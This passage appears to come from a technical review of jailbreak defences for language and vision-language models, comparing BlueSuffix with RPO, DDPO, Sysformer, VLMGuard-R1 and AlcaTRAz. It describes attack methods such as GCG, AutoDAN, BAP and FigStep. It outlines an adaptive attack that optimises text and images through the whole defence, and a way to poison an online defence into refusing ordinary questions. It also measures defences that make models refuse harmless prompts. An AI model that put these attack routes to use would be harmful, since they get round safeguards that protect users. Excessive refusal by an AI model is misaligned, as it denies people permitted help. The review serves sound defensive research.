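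Online learning added only a few milliseconds to the average response time. But replaying old prompts requires extra replies from the target, which would cost money with a commercial API.

### The risks of learning from live traffic

The online rule treats every refused prompt as harmful. If the target wrongly refuses a harmless question, the next update makes it more likely to refuse similar questions, and each new refusal can trigger another update. The phrase search can also mistake an answer for a refusal, because its list includes "That information is not available", which could appear in an honest answer about unpublished sales figures.

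This problem could be much worse on a public service than in the experiment, where a third of the tasks were harmful. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and the target refuses every attack but also 1% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 refusals would be correct and 999 would be mistakes, so about 91% of the prompts used for online training would have the wrong label. Replay would partly counter this if the replayed prompts resembled the ones being refused.

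The rule also provides no direct training signal from a successful jailbreak, because the reply contains no refusal. The defence can therefore become stronger against an attacker's failed attempts while the prompt that worked keeps working. A separate judge that checks replies for harm could supply the missing signal, but its mistakes would also enter the training data.

Users can also influence the defence deliberately. Someone could send many obviously harmful requests written in the vocabulary of, for example, a chemistry course. The target would refuse them, and the updates might then make it refuse other users' ordinary chemistry questions. Damping would slow this if the requests were very similar, but the attacker could vary them. Kaneko and colleagues did not test such manipulation.

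A deployer could reduce these risks by collecting refused prompts, having people check a sample, and testing each updated model on harmless requests before using it, but the defence would then react too slowly to stop an attack in progress. Giving each account its own copy of the small model would keep the response fast and confine any damage to the account that caused it. An attacker with many accounts could still start again with a fresh copy each time.

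## What the measurements show

The BlueSuffix generator learned from one attack, BAP, on one target, LLaVA, and does not change after training. Zhao and colleagues also tested it with other attacks, questions and targets. GPT-4o classified the replies as harmful or harmless, both in training and in these tests.

### Attack success rates

Two of the attacks, Visual Adversarial Attacks (VAA) and ImgJP, alter only the picture. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and AutoDAN alter only the text, with AutoDAN searching for jailbreaks that read naturally. BAP alters both. Zhao and colleagues compared BlueSuffix with the image purifier alone, a safety prompt placed before the user's text, and the two combined. They also tested three defences that retrain the target, including Continuous Adversarial Training (CAT).

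| Attack | Questions | Target | ASR, no defence | ASR, best rival | ASR, BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | 40 | LLaVA | 57.5% | 5% (CAT) | 0% |
| ImgJP | 100 | LLaVA | 75% | 17% (CAT) | 0% |
| GCG | 100 | LLaVA | 60% | 7% (CAT) | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100 | LLaVA | 80% | 25% (image purifier and safety prompt) | 0% |
| BAP | 1,680 | LLaVA | 61.02% | 11.84% (image purifier and safety prompt) | 4.65% |
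| BAP | 1,680 | MiniGPT-4 | 62.26% | 16.07% (image purifier and safety prompt) | 9.37% |
| BAP | 1,680 | InstructBLIP | 58.48% | 19.29% (image purifier and safety prompt) | 6.78% |
| BAP, pictures computed on LLaVA | 1,680 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.98% | 2.22% (safety prompt) | 0.47% |

BlueSuffix also had an attack success rate of zero against the first four attacks on the other three targets. With 100 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with 40 questions, about 7%. The generator did not train on these attacks, so the zeros are good evidence that the whole system works against attacks other than BAP.

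These results are weaker evidence for the suffix, because the text purifier may account for many of them. Following the purifier's printed instructions, GPT-4o first decides whether a question hides a security or ethical risk. If it finds none, it returns the question unchanged. Otherwise it rewrites the question so that a language model will more easily recognise the problem and refuse. LLaVA therefore receives requests that a much stronger model has already screened. Llama-3-8B-Instruct can also do the screening. With it as the purifier, the attack success rate under BAP was 4.98% on LLaVA, slightly higher than with GPT-4o, and 6.16% on MiniGPT-4, lower than with GPT-4o.

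The BAP figures are averages over 13 topics, and each topic counts equally whether it has 44 questions or 167. Zhao and colleagues' results for individual topics show large gains where the undefended target almost always complied, and small gains or losses elsewhere. These are some of the results for MiniGPT-4:

| Topic | No defence | Image purifier and safety prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|
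| Fraud | 98.70% | 28.57% | 14.29% |
| Illegal activity | 97.90% | 30.93% | 11.34% |
| Legal opinion | 24.62% | 4.62% | 6.15% |
| Political lobbying | 23.53% | 5.23% | 9.80% |
| Financial advice | 4.19% | 1.80% | 7.19% |

On financial advice, BlueSuffix increased the number of harmful replies from 7 to about 12 out of 167. Zhao and colleagues blame the text purifier. They say the target model can recognise the original jailbreak, but after the purifier rewrites the prompt, the model often gives a harmful answer with a disclaimer. They say the suffix only partly corrects this.

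### The suffix's own share

To separate the effects of BlueSuffix's three parts, Zhao and colleagues repeated the BAP test with some of them switched off. The table also includes their results for the image purifier alone, which they report as a rival defence. The Gemini results use images computed on LLaVA.

| Parts in use | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02% | 62.26% | 40.98% |
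| Image purifier | 32.47% | 22.83% | 2.73% |
| Text purifier | 22.44% | 18.23% | 1.92% |
| Suffix generator | 22.63% | 16.70% | 1.78% |
| Both purifiers | 18.19% | 14.94% | 1.85% |
| Image purifier and suffix generator | 19.77% | 14.28% | 1.46% |
| Text purifier and suffix generator | 15.42% | 14.11% | 1.35% |
| All three | 4.65% | 9.37% | 0.47% |

The suffix generator alone protected LLaVA about as well as the text purifier, which was GPT-4o. That is a strong result for a model as small as GPT-2.

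The suffix's effect depends on which other defences are already in place. On LLaVA, it lowers the attack success rate by 38.4 percentage points on its own, by 7.0 points when added to the text purifier, by 12.7 when added to the image purifier, and by 13.5 when added to both. One fair way to divide the credit is to average each part's effect over all six orders in which the parts could be added. By this method, the suffix accounts for 20.6 points of the full system's 56.4-point reduction, the text purifier for 21.5 and the image purifier for 14.3.

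On LLaVA, adding the image purifier to the suffix generator barely helps, lowering the ASR from 22.63% to 19.77%. Adding it to the text purifier and suffix generator together lowers the ASR from 15.42% to 4.65%. This is odd, because we would normally expect a third layer to help less than a second.

A possible explanation is that the generator was trained with both purifiers running and LLaVA as the target, so it works best only in that arrangement. The smaller drop on MiniGPT-4, from 14.11% to 9.37%, fits this explanation. But Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the generator for each arrangement, and they report only one figure for each, with no measure of variation between runs.

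The ablation also lacks the comparison that matters most for deciding whether to train a generator, which is to put a fixed text in the suffix's place behind both purifiers. The nearest available comparison uses only the image purifier:

| Defence | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt alone | 28.36% | 21.42% | 2.22% |
| Suffix generator alone | 22.63% | 16.70% | 1.78% |
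| Image purifier and safety prompt | 11.84% | 16.07% | 2.92% |
| Image purifier and suffix generator | 19.77% | 14.28% | 1.46% |

Alone, the generator did better than the safety prompt on all three target models. With the image purifier added, the safety prompt did clearly better on LLaVA, the model the generator was trained on, and slightly worse on the other two. If the safety prompt gained as much from the text purifier as the suffix did, the full system might work just as well without a trained generator. Zhao and colleagues did not test that combination or suffixes from an untrained GPT-2.

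### New questions and new targets

RedTeam-2K, a separate set of 2,000 harmful questions covering 16 safety policies, is a fairer test than MM-SafetyBench, which also supplied the training questions. Zhao and colleagues used the questions as written, with a clean picture, and then again after strengthening them with BAP.

| Target | Plain questions, no defence | Plain questions, BlueSuffix | BAP, no defence | BAP, BlueSuffix |
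|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 33.80% | 8.00% | 80.20% | 7.05% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.15% | 16.95% | 82.20% | 14.90% |
| InstructBLIP | 30.05% | 10.10% | 77.05% | 9.60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BAP pictures from LLaVA | 3.25% | 2.40% | 52.95% | 2.50% |

Against BAP, the defence held up well on new questions. The weakest result is for MiniGPT-4 on plain questions, where BlueSuffix reduced the number of harmful replies from 583 to 339. With the defence on, all three open models gave harmful replies slightly more often to plain questions than to the jailbroken versions. Perhaps the text purifier more often treats plain questions as harmless and passes them on unchanged. The suffix generator was also trained only on BAP prompts, so its training prepared it less well for plain questions.

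The improvement for Gemini on plain questions is too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues list this test three times, once for each open model on which they computed BAP pictures. Since plain questions come with clean pictures, the three entries seem to be repeats of the same measurement. Gemini gave 48, 58 and 51 harmful replies with BlueSuffix, compared with 65 without it. The repeats differ by up to 10 replies, which is more than the smallest improvement of 7.

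Zhao and colleagues take the results on the other targets as evidence that the generator transfers well, because it was trained only on LLaVA's replies. However, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP all use versions of the same language model, Vicuna, and differ mainly in how they connect it to an image encoder, so a suffix that works on one has a good chance of working on the others. Even so, adding the suffix to both purifiers removed 74% of the remaining harmful replies to BAP on LLaVA but only 37% on MiniGPT-4.

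Gemini is the only unrelated target in the paper. The purifiers reduced its attack success rate (ASR) to 1.85%, and the suffix removed about three-quarters of what remained. Either the image purifier or a safety prompt was enough to bring Gemini's ASR below 3%, so the Gemini results show little about how much a suffix can add.

### The cost on harmless prompts

To measure side effects, Zhao and colleagues took 500 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, paired each with a harmless picture, and had GPT-4o decide whether LLaVA's reply dealt with the instruction accurately.

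| Defence | Accurate replies | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 408 | 81.6% |
| Image purifier | 394 | 78.8% |
| BlueSuffix | 390 | 78.0% |
| Safety prompt | 374 | 74.8% |
| Image purifier and safety prompt | 370 | 74.0% |

BlueSuffix reduced the number of accurate replies by 18, and the image purifier alone reduced it by 14, so the text purifier and the suffix may have done very little harm in this test. But the sample is small. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent, the 95% range for BlueSuffix's true effect on accuracy runs from a gain of about 1 percentage point to a loss of about 9. Using the same 500 instructions in both conditions probably narrows that range somewhat.

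The choice of instructions matters more than their number. AlpacaEval's instructions make sense without a picture, so LLaVA could ignore a damaged picture and still answer well. They also include few harmless questions that sound dangerous, whose answers a safety reminder is most likely to make worse.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the meaning of each MM-SafetyBench question before and after the text purifier and the suffix generator processed it. The average similarity was 4.82 out of 5. A score of 5 requires only that the two texts share a main idea or context, so a question followed by a long warning could easily qualify. The comparison used harmful questions, so it doesn't show how much the processing changes the meaning of harmless ones.

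### The mutual-information claim

To support their claim that the suffix makes use of the picture as well as the text, Zhao and colleagues compared four estimates of mutual information from the same 50 purified attacks:

| Inputs | Mutual information with the output |
|---|---|
| Picture | 1.4093 |
| Text | 2.7756 |
| Picture and text | 4.3667 |
| Picture, text and suffix | 4.4728 |

They call the rise in the last row strong evidence, but the chain rule for mutual information shows why an added input can never lower the true value:

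I(V, X, S; Y) = I(V, X; Y) + I(S; Y | V, X),

where V is the picture, X the text, S the suffix and Y the output. The last term, the information that the suffix adds about the output once the picture and text are known, is never negative. Appending random words would also raise the total if they had any effect on the wording of LLaVA's reply.

The claim concerns a different quantity, I(S; V | X), which is zero in BlueSuffix because the generator draws the suffix from the text alone.

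The estimates are also doubtful. Identifying one of 50 equally likely examples takes ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. If the table's figures are in nats, the last two exceed this, and a sample of 50 can hardly support values that high. Zhao and colleagues also chose only attacks that failed both with and without the suffix, so the test leaves out every case in which the suffix changed whether the reply was harmful.

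### The adaptive attack

For their adaptive test, Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows every part of BlueSuffix, including the trained generator. The attacker takes the prompt and picture that BlueSuffix produces, applies BAP to them again, and submits the result. BlueSuffix then purifies this new version before LLaVA receives it. The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%.

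The percentages for each topic imply that the number of harmful replies rose from about 75 to about 90 out of 1,680. A difference of 15 could easily be due to chance. Harmful replies on legal opinion, for example, rose from 4 to 10, while those on hate speech fell from 12 to 10.

The attack was therefore hardly better than the ordinary one, which is unsurprising because the attacker knows how the defence works but makes almost no use of that knowledge. BAP computes its picture pattern to make LLaVA comply, and as Zhao and colleagues describe the test, that calculation does not include the purifiers or the suffix. The second round of purification can remove the second pattern just as the first round removed the first.

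A proper adaptive attack would optimise against the whole system. For the text, an attacker could send each candidate wording through the purifier, the generator and the target, keep the wordings that came closest to a harmful reply, and revise them. For the picture, the attacker could optimise the pattern through the steps that add and remove noise, averaging over many random draws so that it survives purification. Both are practical for an attacker with copies of the components, because the image purifier, LLaVA and the generator's starting model are all public. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks might get past BlueSuffix. They found that repeating BAP did not, at least on LLaVA, the target for which they trained the generator.

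### Later tests

Another research team later ran BlueSuffix as a baseline while testing a rival defence. The team used LLaVA-1.5-7B again and added Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer, unrelated model. It replaced GPT-4o as the judge with Llama Guard 3, which had not been used in the BlueSuffix generator's reward or original results.

| Test | LLaVA, no defence | LLaVA, BlueSuffix | Qwen2-VL, no defence | Qwen2-VL, BlueSuffix |
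|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 86.6% | 38.4% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| GCG | 94.0% | 53.0% | 79.0% | 23.0% |
| BAP | 97.0% | 43.0% | 82.0% | 21.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58.2% | 39.8% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| SPA-VL | 45.6% | 8.3% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| FigStep | 74.9% | 72.3% | 26.6% | 21.1% |

BlueSuffix stopped many attacks, and on Qwen2-VL it removed most of the harmful replies to the first three attack methods. But on LLaVA, ImgJP and GCG still succeeded 38% and 53% of the time.

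The two sets of results are not directly comparable. The undefended rates were higher in the later test, so its attacks were stronger or its judge stricter. Researchers also have little reason to tune a rival method carefully, and a different purifier or a poorly configured generator could explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues, for their part, had a strong incentive to get the best results from their own system. The later figures suggest that the zeros may depend on the original conditions.

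FigStep bears directly on the claim about pictures because it puts the harmful request in the picture and leaves the text harmless, for instance by asking for the steps of the activity shown. A generator that really used the picture should help here, but BlueSuffix lowered LLaVA's ASR by less than 3 points. The text purifier cannot read the picture either, and the image purifier is designed to remove hidden noise, not legible words.

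The later test also showed a much larger loss on harmless questions. It used MM-Vet, whose questions require a model to recognise objects, read text in pictures and reason about what they show. With BlueSuffix, LLaVA's score fell from 27.9 to 15.6 and Qwen2-VL's from 52.3 to 13.4. Qwen2-VL refused 35.8% of the questions, compared with 3.7% without a defence, so refusals explain only part of its lower score. Its score for reading text in pictures fell from 57.7 to 10.2, possibly because image purification blurred the text. The small loss that Zhao and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval probably does not generalise to questions that depend on the picture.

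Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the full original experiment, or a test of BlueSuffix on a model released in 2025 or 2026. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences on models that read images, runs 13 attacks on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL. BlueSuffix is not among the 13 defences it lists as working outside the target model. The results on Gemini 1.5 Flash are therefore still the best indication of how BlueSuffix would perform on a commercial model, though current models may respond quite differently to both the attacks and the suffixes.

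## Defences that need no trained suffix generator

Zhao and colleagues never tested BlueSuffix with both purifiers and a fixed text in place of the generated suffixes, so their results don't show whether a deployer needs a generator. A fixed string takes almost no computation to use. A deployer who has the target model's weights can also compute a defence inside the model, and a program can learn to edit prompts without reinforcement learning.

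### One fixed string for every prompt

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, search for a single 20-token suffix to attach to every prompt. Their method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), uses two losses, each a negative log probability. The adversarial loss L_adv is low when the target is likely to give a chosen harmful reply, and the safe loss L_safe is low when it is likely to refuse. For a harmful request x and a set of jailbreaks 𝒜, the best suffix s solves

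min_s L_safe( A\*(x) ‖ s ), where A\* = argmin_{A ∈ 𝒜} L_adv( A(x) ‖ s ).

The inner problem is to find the jailbreak that works best against the current suffix, and the outer problem is to find the suffix that best restores the refusal. Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, by analogy with training image classifiers on the worst inputs an attacker can find. It is not strictly minimax, because the two sides have different losses, but the attacker's loss includes the suffix, so the attacker has to overcome the defence. The sentinel's attacker was rewarded on undefended replies, so it did not have to overcome the defence during training.

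The program alternates between the two problems. Every ten steps, it selects the jailbreak with the lowest adversarial loss for each training prompt. If the jailbreak is an automated search, such as GCG, the program reruns the search until it breaks the current suffix or reaches a fixed compute limit. At every step, the program also improves the suffix by using the gradient of the safe loss to list 256 promising replacements for each token. It then samples trial suffixes from these lists, calculates their exact losses and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

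The gradient can pass through the target because the program scores the probability of a fixed refusal without sampling a reply. This requires the weights of some model, but the finished suffix is ordinary text that a deployer can send to any API. The search also takes little compute, needing 500 steps on one A100 graphics processor in a later version of the RPO paper.

Zhou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests and four jailbreaks to find a suffix for Starling-7B, an open model. They then tested it on 50 other requests with 20 other jailbreaks and judged the replies by hand. The average attack success rate fell from 84% to 8.66%. Goal Prioritization, a handwritten system prompt with examples, reduced it only to 65%.

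The same suffix also helped GPT-4, though less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that RPO cut the success rate of GUARD, the strongest attack on GPT-4, from 92% to 6%. In the full results, the suffix alone left it at 20%. Reaching 6% required adding 355 tokens of example conversations. The suffix alone lowered GPT-4's win rate on ordinary instructions by only one point, but adding the examples lowered it from 94.3% to 81.8%.

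Fixed suffixes have defended poorly against attackers who know them. Zhou and colleagues concede that an attacker can break a particular RPO suffix, and claim only that the resulting jailbreak does not work against other RPO suffixes.

### Other ways to choose the string

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in LLMs through Defensive Suffix Generation*, a different team from the one that trained answering models with separate rewards, combine the two losses into one:

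L_total = L_def − α · log(L_adv), with α = 0.01.

L_def is the loss on a written refusal, and L_adv is the loss on a harmful answer. Lowering the total loss makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The logarithm scales the gradient of L_adv by α/L_adv, so this term has the most weight when the harmful answer is likely. Its weight is 0.02 at L_adv = 0.5 and 0.002 at L_adv = 5. L_def always has a weight of 1, so the refusal term dominates the search.

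Kim and colleagues ran the search on two small models, with 270 million and about 1 billion weights, and used the resulting suffixes on four models with 7 to 13 billion, so they did not need the target models' weights. A small model also has a much simpler task here than GPT-2 has in BlueSuffix, because it helps find one string and is not used again.

The suffixes reduced the average ASR on every target. On Llama-2-7B, for example, the smaller model's suffix reduced it from 30% to 8%. That average combines verdicts from two judges, and these differed widely. GPT-3.5 classified 53% of undefended Llama-2-7B's replies as harmful, while GPT-4 classified 16%. Kim and colleagues also appear to have tested harmful requests without jailbreaks, and they mention no separate set of test requests.

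*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) instead describes a fixed prefix, placed before the user's text. Its training alternates between updating an attack string and updating the defence, and includes harmless prompts, whereas RPO's objective covers only harmful ones. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) uses a readable string and directly compares placing it as a prefix and as a suffix. The suffix version's ASR was 7% lower than the prefix version's against ordinary GCG attacks, and 42% lower against attacks adapted to the defence. Answers to ordinary prompts were also slightly better with the suffix. These results support placing defensive text last, whether a search or a generator writes it.

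### Computing the defence inside the target

A fixed defensive string stays the same whether the prompt asks how to make a bomb or asks about a failed exam. In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes fixed defences fail on hard cases. Their alternative, Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), adapts to each prompt without writing any text.

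A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a vector, or list of numbers. DDPO first compares the last-token vectors of harmful and harmless prompts at each layer and picks the layer where their average similarity is lowest. In the five models that Obidov and colleagues tested, the chosen layer was typically between 62% and 81% of the way through the stack.

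When a prompt arrives, a small two-layer network reads the last token's vector at that layer and computes one new vector. DDPO inserts this after the user's tokens, as if it were an extra token, and the remaining layers process it with the rest. The computation happens once per prompt. Training changes only the small network, and minimises

L = λ_harmful · L_harmful + λ_benign · L_benign,

where the first loss compares the target's output with a refusal and the second compares it with a helpful answer.

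Obidov and colleagues trained on 50 examples of two kinds of jailbreak and tested on 230 prompts for each of nine attack types. They also tested on 500 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a request for help apologizing after "bombing" a test. The table includes their own test of RPO and a version of DDPO that inserts the same learned vector for every prompt.

| Target | ASR, no defence | ASR, RPO | ASR, same vector for all | ASR, DDPO | Harmless prompts answered, RPO | Harmless prompts answered, DDPO |
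|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 2.6% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 70.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 58.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 3.0% | 47.2% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 70.0% | 93.2% |
| OpenChat-7B | 71.2% | 71.4% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |

RPO did much worse here than in its own paper. It had no effect on OpenChat, and it protected Vicuna largely by making it useless. Vicuna's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 26.0%, which is about the score expected from guessing. RPO could probably do better with careful tuning, but the Vicuna result shows that a search whose objective rewards only refusal can find a suffix that ruins the model's other abilities.

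The undefended figures need some caution because they can't come from the same 230 prompts. Some of them, such as 3.12% for one attack on Llama 3, don't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 230. The comparison between the fixed vector and DDPO is better controlled, because both used the same training data, layer and test prompts.

That comparison is good evidence that adapting to the prompt can help, but it may be weak evidence about suffixes. DDPO reads a layer chosen because harmful and harmless prompts are already far apart there, so its small network may only need to recognise the type of prompt and insert one of two signals, "refuse" or "answer". GPT-2 has to work out the difference from the text itself. The fixed vector also has far fewer trainable parameters than the network, which could partly explain why it failed.

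### The objection to a GPT-2 generator

Obidov and colleagues considered fine-tuning GPT-2 to write a prefix or suffix for each prompt, but rejected this as the "naive" way to adapt. They argued that it adds latency, because both the small model and the target have to read the prompt, and that a model small enough to be fast may misunderstand complex prompts and steer the target wrongly.

They measured neither problem. Their experiments include no GPT-2 generator and report no response times, even for DDPO.

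Generating a suffix with GPT-2 probably takes little computation. The work needed to process a token is roughly proportional to a model's number of weights. If GPT-2 reads 100 tokens and writes 20, and a 7-billion-weight target then reads all 120 and writes 200 more, GPT-2 does less than 1% as much work as the target. The user would still notice some delay if the target had to wait for the 20-token suffix. In the full BlueSuffix system, calling GPT-4o to rewrite the prompt would probably take much longer than running GPT-2.

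The second objection is stronger, because GPT-2 is poor at interpreting prompts and nobody has tested a trained suffix generator on a large set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. But the generator may not need to interpret the prompt, because its suffix can leave the target model to judge whether the prompt is harmful. BlueSuffix's generator on its own also protected LLaVA about as well as GPT-4o's rewriting did, which would be surprising if small models were incapable of this task.

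Unlike a suffix generator, DDPO needs the target model's weights during training and access to its internal vectors every time someone sends a prompt. Obidov and colleagues consider this reasonable because they assume that the defender develops or hosts the model. A company that rents a model through an API cannot use DDPO. Even a company with several open models would need to choose a layer and train a network for each one, while it could try a single suffix generator on all of them.

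### Adapting the system prompt

*Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the system prompt to each user prompt. A small transformer adjusts the embeddings of an ordinary system prompt, which are the vectors a model converts tokens into before its first layer. In each of two rounds, the system prompt's vectors first exchange information with one another, then draw information from the user's prompt. The adjusted vectors need not correspond to real words, so a deployer cannot send them through a text API.

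As in DDPO, gradients pass through the frozen target, and training changes only the added part. The main losses reward a stock refusal to harmful prompts and a helpful answer to harmless ones. Another loss separates the target's final representations of the two kinds of prompt, and an optional one keeps the new system prompt close to the original so that it retains the deployer's instructions. Sharma and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion weights because passing gradients through larger ones took too much memory.

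These are their results on plain requests from JailbreakBench. The test had only 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, so each prompt accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

| Target | Harmful refused, ordinary system prompt | Harmful refused, Sysformer | Harmless refused, ordinary system prompt | Harmless refused, Sysformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33% | 93% | 7% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 90% | 70% | 7% |
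| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97% | 30% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% | 90% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 100% | 13% | 10% |

Sysformer made the permissive models stricter and the strict ones more willing to answer harmless questions. The second effect is valuable, since training a defence only on attacks does not encourage it. Learning one fixed set of system-prompt embeddings with the same losses had much less effect. For example, Llama-2 still refused 57% of harmless prompts with the fixed embeddings.

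When trained only on plain requests, Sysformer protected models against jailbreaks no better than the simpler methods did. Sharma and colleagues then added examples of six attack types to the training data and reported large gains. When they widened the test to 28 attack types, 22 of them new to Sysformer, the average refusal rate ranged from 48% on Zephyr to 73% on Mistral, so it generalised to some new attacks, but many still got through.

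Sharma and colleagues measured 21 to 27 seconds of added time across the JailbreakBench test. The fixed embeddings, which need no computation for each prompt, added about as much, so the extra time seems to come from something other than adapting the system prompt. The researchers also warn that adaptation might create a new opening for attackers, because the user's text now influences the system prompt.

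### Learning from examples

A deployer who wants text that adapts to each prompt can train a model to imitate good rewrites. Chen, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMGuard-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter rewriter this way for target models that accept images. Unlike BlueSuffix's generator, the rewriter can read the image as well as the text. One example pairs the text "I want to embrace the new world" with a view down from a rooftop. Neither is alarming alone, but together they may suggest that the user is thinking of suicide.

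Chen and colleagues built each training example from a prompt with a safe and an unsafe reply. They used a larger model to identify what was wrong with the unsafe reply, trace the cause to the text, the picture or the combination of the two, and write a safer prompt. The rewriter then learned to produce that prompt from the original text and picture alone. The data contained about 9,000 examples aimed at safety and 1,000 harmless ones.

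GPT-4o scored the safety of replies from 0 to 10. On SIUO, a test of combinations like the rooftop example, LLaVA's score rose from 3.8 to 6.8, and the average across five targets rose by about 44%. But the helpfulness score of the largest target, InternVL2.5-78B, fell from 63.0 to 50.6 on the same test. On a separate set of safe prompts, all five targets stayed within two points of their undefended scores. This depended on the 1,000 harmless examples, without which one target's score on safe prompts fell from 93 to 73.

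Chen and colleagues write that good examples remove the need for reinforcement learning, but they report no version trained with it. Results from the rewriting methods of Huang and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues are mixed on whether reinforcement learning adds safety after supervised training. A rewriter trained by imitation learns to match the example even if another wording would have worked better on the target, because its rewrites aren't tested on the target during training. But since no judge scores the rewrites, the rewriter can't learn to exploit a judge's flaws.

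The rewriter is also about fifty times as large as GPT-2 and as large as some of the models it protects. A developer could plausibly use the same kind of data to train a much smaller model to write suffixes, and add reinforcement learning only if tests showed a gain.

### Evolving rules from a judge's score

AlcaTRAz, a method by Reš and colleagues, learns from a judge, as a suffix generator does, but doesn't train a neural network. Instead, it evolves a set of rules for inserting punctuation into the user's prompt. A rule might put "!!!" before a word near the start and a bracket before another word halfway through. Reš and colleagues hope the added punctuation will disrupt jailbreaks, which may depend on exact wording, without changing the meaning of ordinary questions.

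The program starts with 50 random sets of rules and applies each to 230 training prompts. A target replies to the altered prompts, and a judge scores how fully each reply meets the harmful request, from 0 to 10. The fitness of a set of rules is the negative of

Σ_i J_i + 0.01 · Σ_i (added length / original length)_i,

where J_i is the judge's score for prompt i. The program keeps the two best sets, then makes the others by recombining and randomly changing the more successful ones. After 105 generations, this comes to as many as 1.2 million replies and verdicts, more than twice the higher estimate for BlueSuffix. But once the search ends, applying the rules takes almost no computation.

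Across 33 open models and 22 jailbreak methods, the average harm score fell from 6.65 to 4.48, while the quality score for short harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. However, 26.9% of the replies to harmful prompts scored 8 or more for harm. Reš and colleagues did not test attackers who know the rules, and they used the same judge for training and testing. They also did not compare the evolved rules with random punctuation, so learning may have contributed little.

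AlcaTRAz shows that learning from a black-box target does not require reinforcement learning. The same kind of search could look for one fixed suffix, using a judge's scores and no weights. That would provide an inexpensive baseline that any trained generator should outperform.

In the table, "text only" means that the method needs nothing from the target beyond its ordinary inputs and replies.

| Method | Access needed | Depends on the prompt? | Training signal | Added cost per query |
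|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained suffix generator | Text only | Yes | Judge's verdict on the target's reply | GPT-2 writes a suffix, and the target reads it |
| RPO | Weights of the target or a substitute, for the search only | No | Probability of a refusal under the strongest jailbreak | 20 more tokens to read |
| Suffix of Kim and colleagues | Weights of a small substitute, for the search only | No | Probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer | A short fixed text to read |
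| DDPO | Target's weights in training and internal vectors in use | Yes | Probabilities of a refusal or a helpful answer | A two-layer network and one extra vector |
| Sysformer | Target's weights in training and input embeddings in use | Yes | Mainly the probabilities of a refusal or a helpful answer | A small transformer adjusts the system prompt |
| VLMGuard-R1 | Text and pictures only | Yes | A larger model's example rewrites | A 7-billion-weight model rewrites the prompt |
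| AlcaTRAz | Text only | Only on its length and word positions | Judge's score from 0 to 10 | A simple text edit and some extra tokens |
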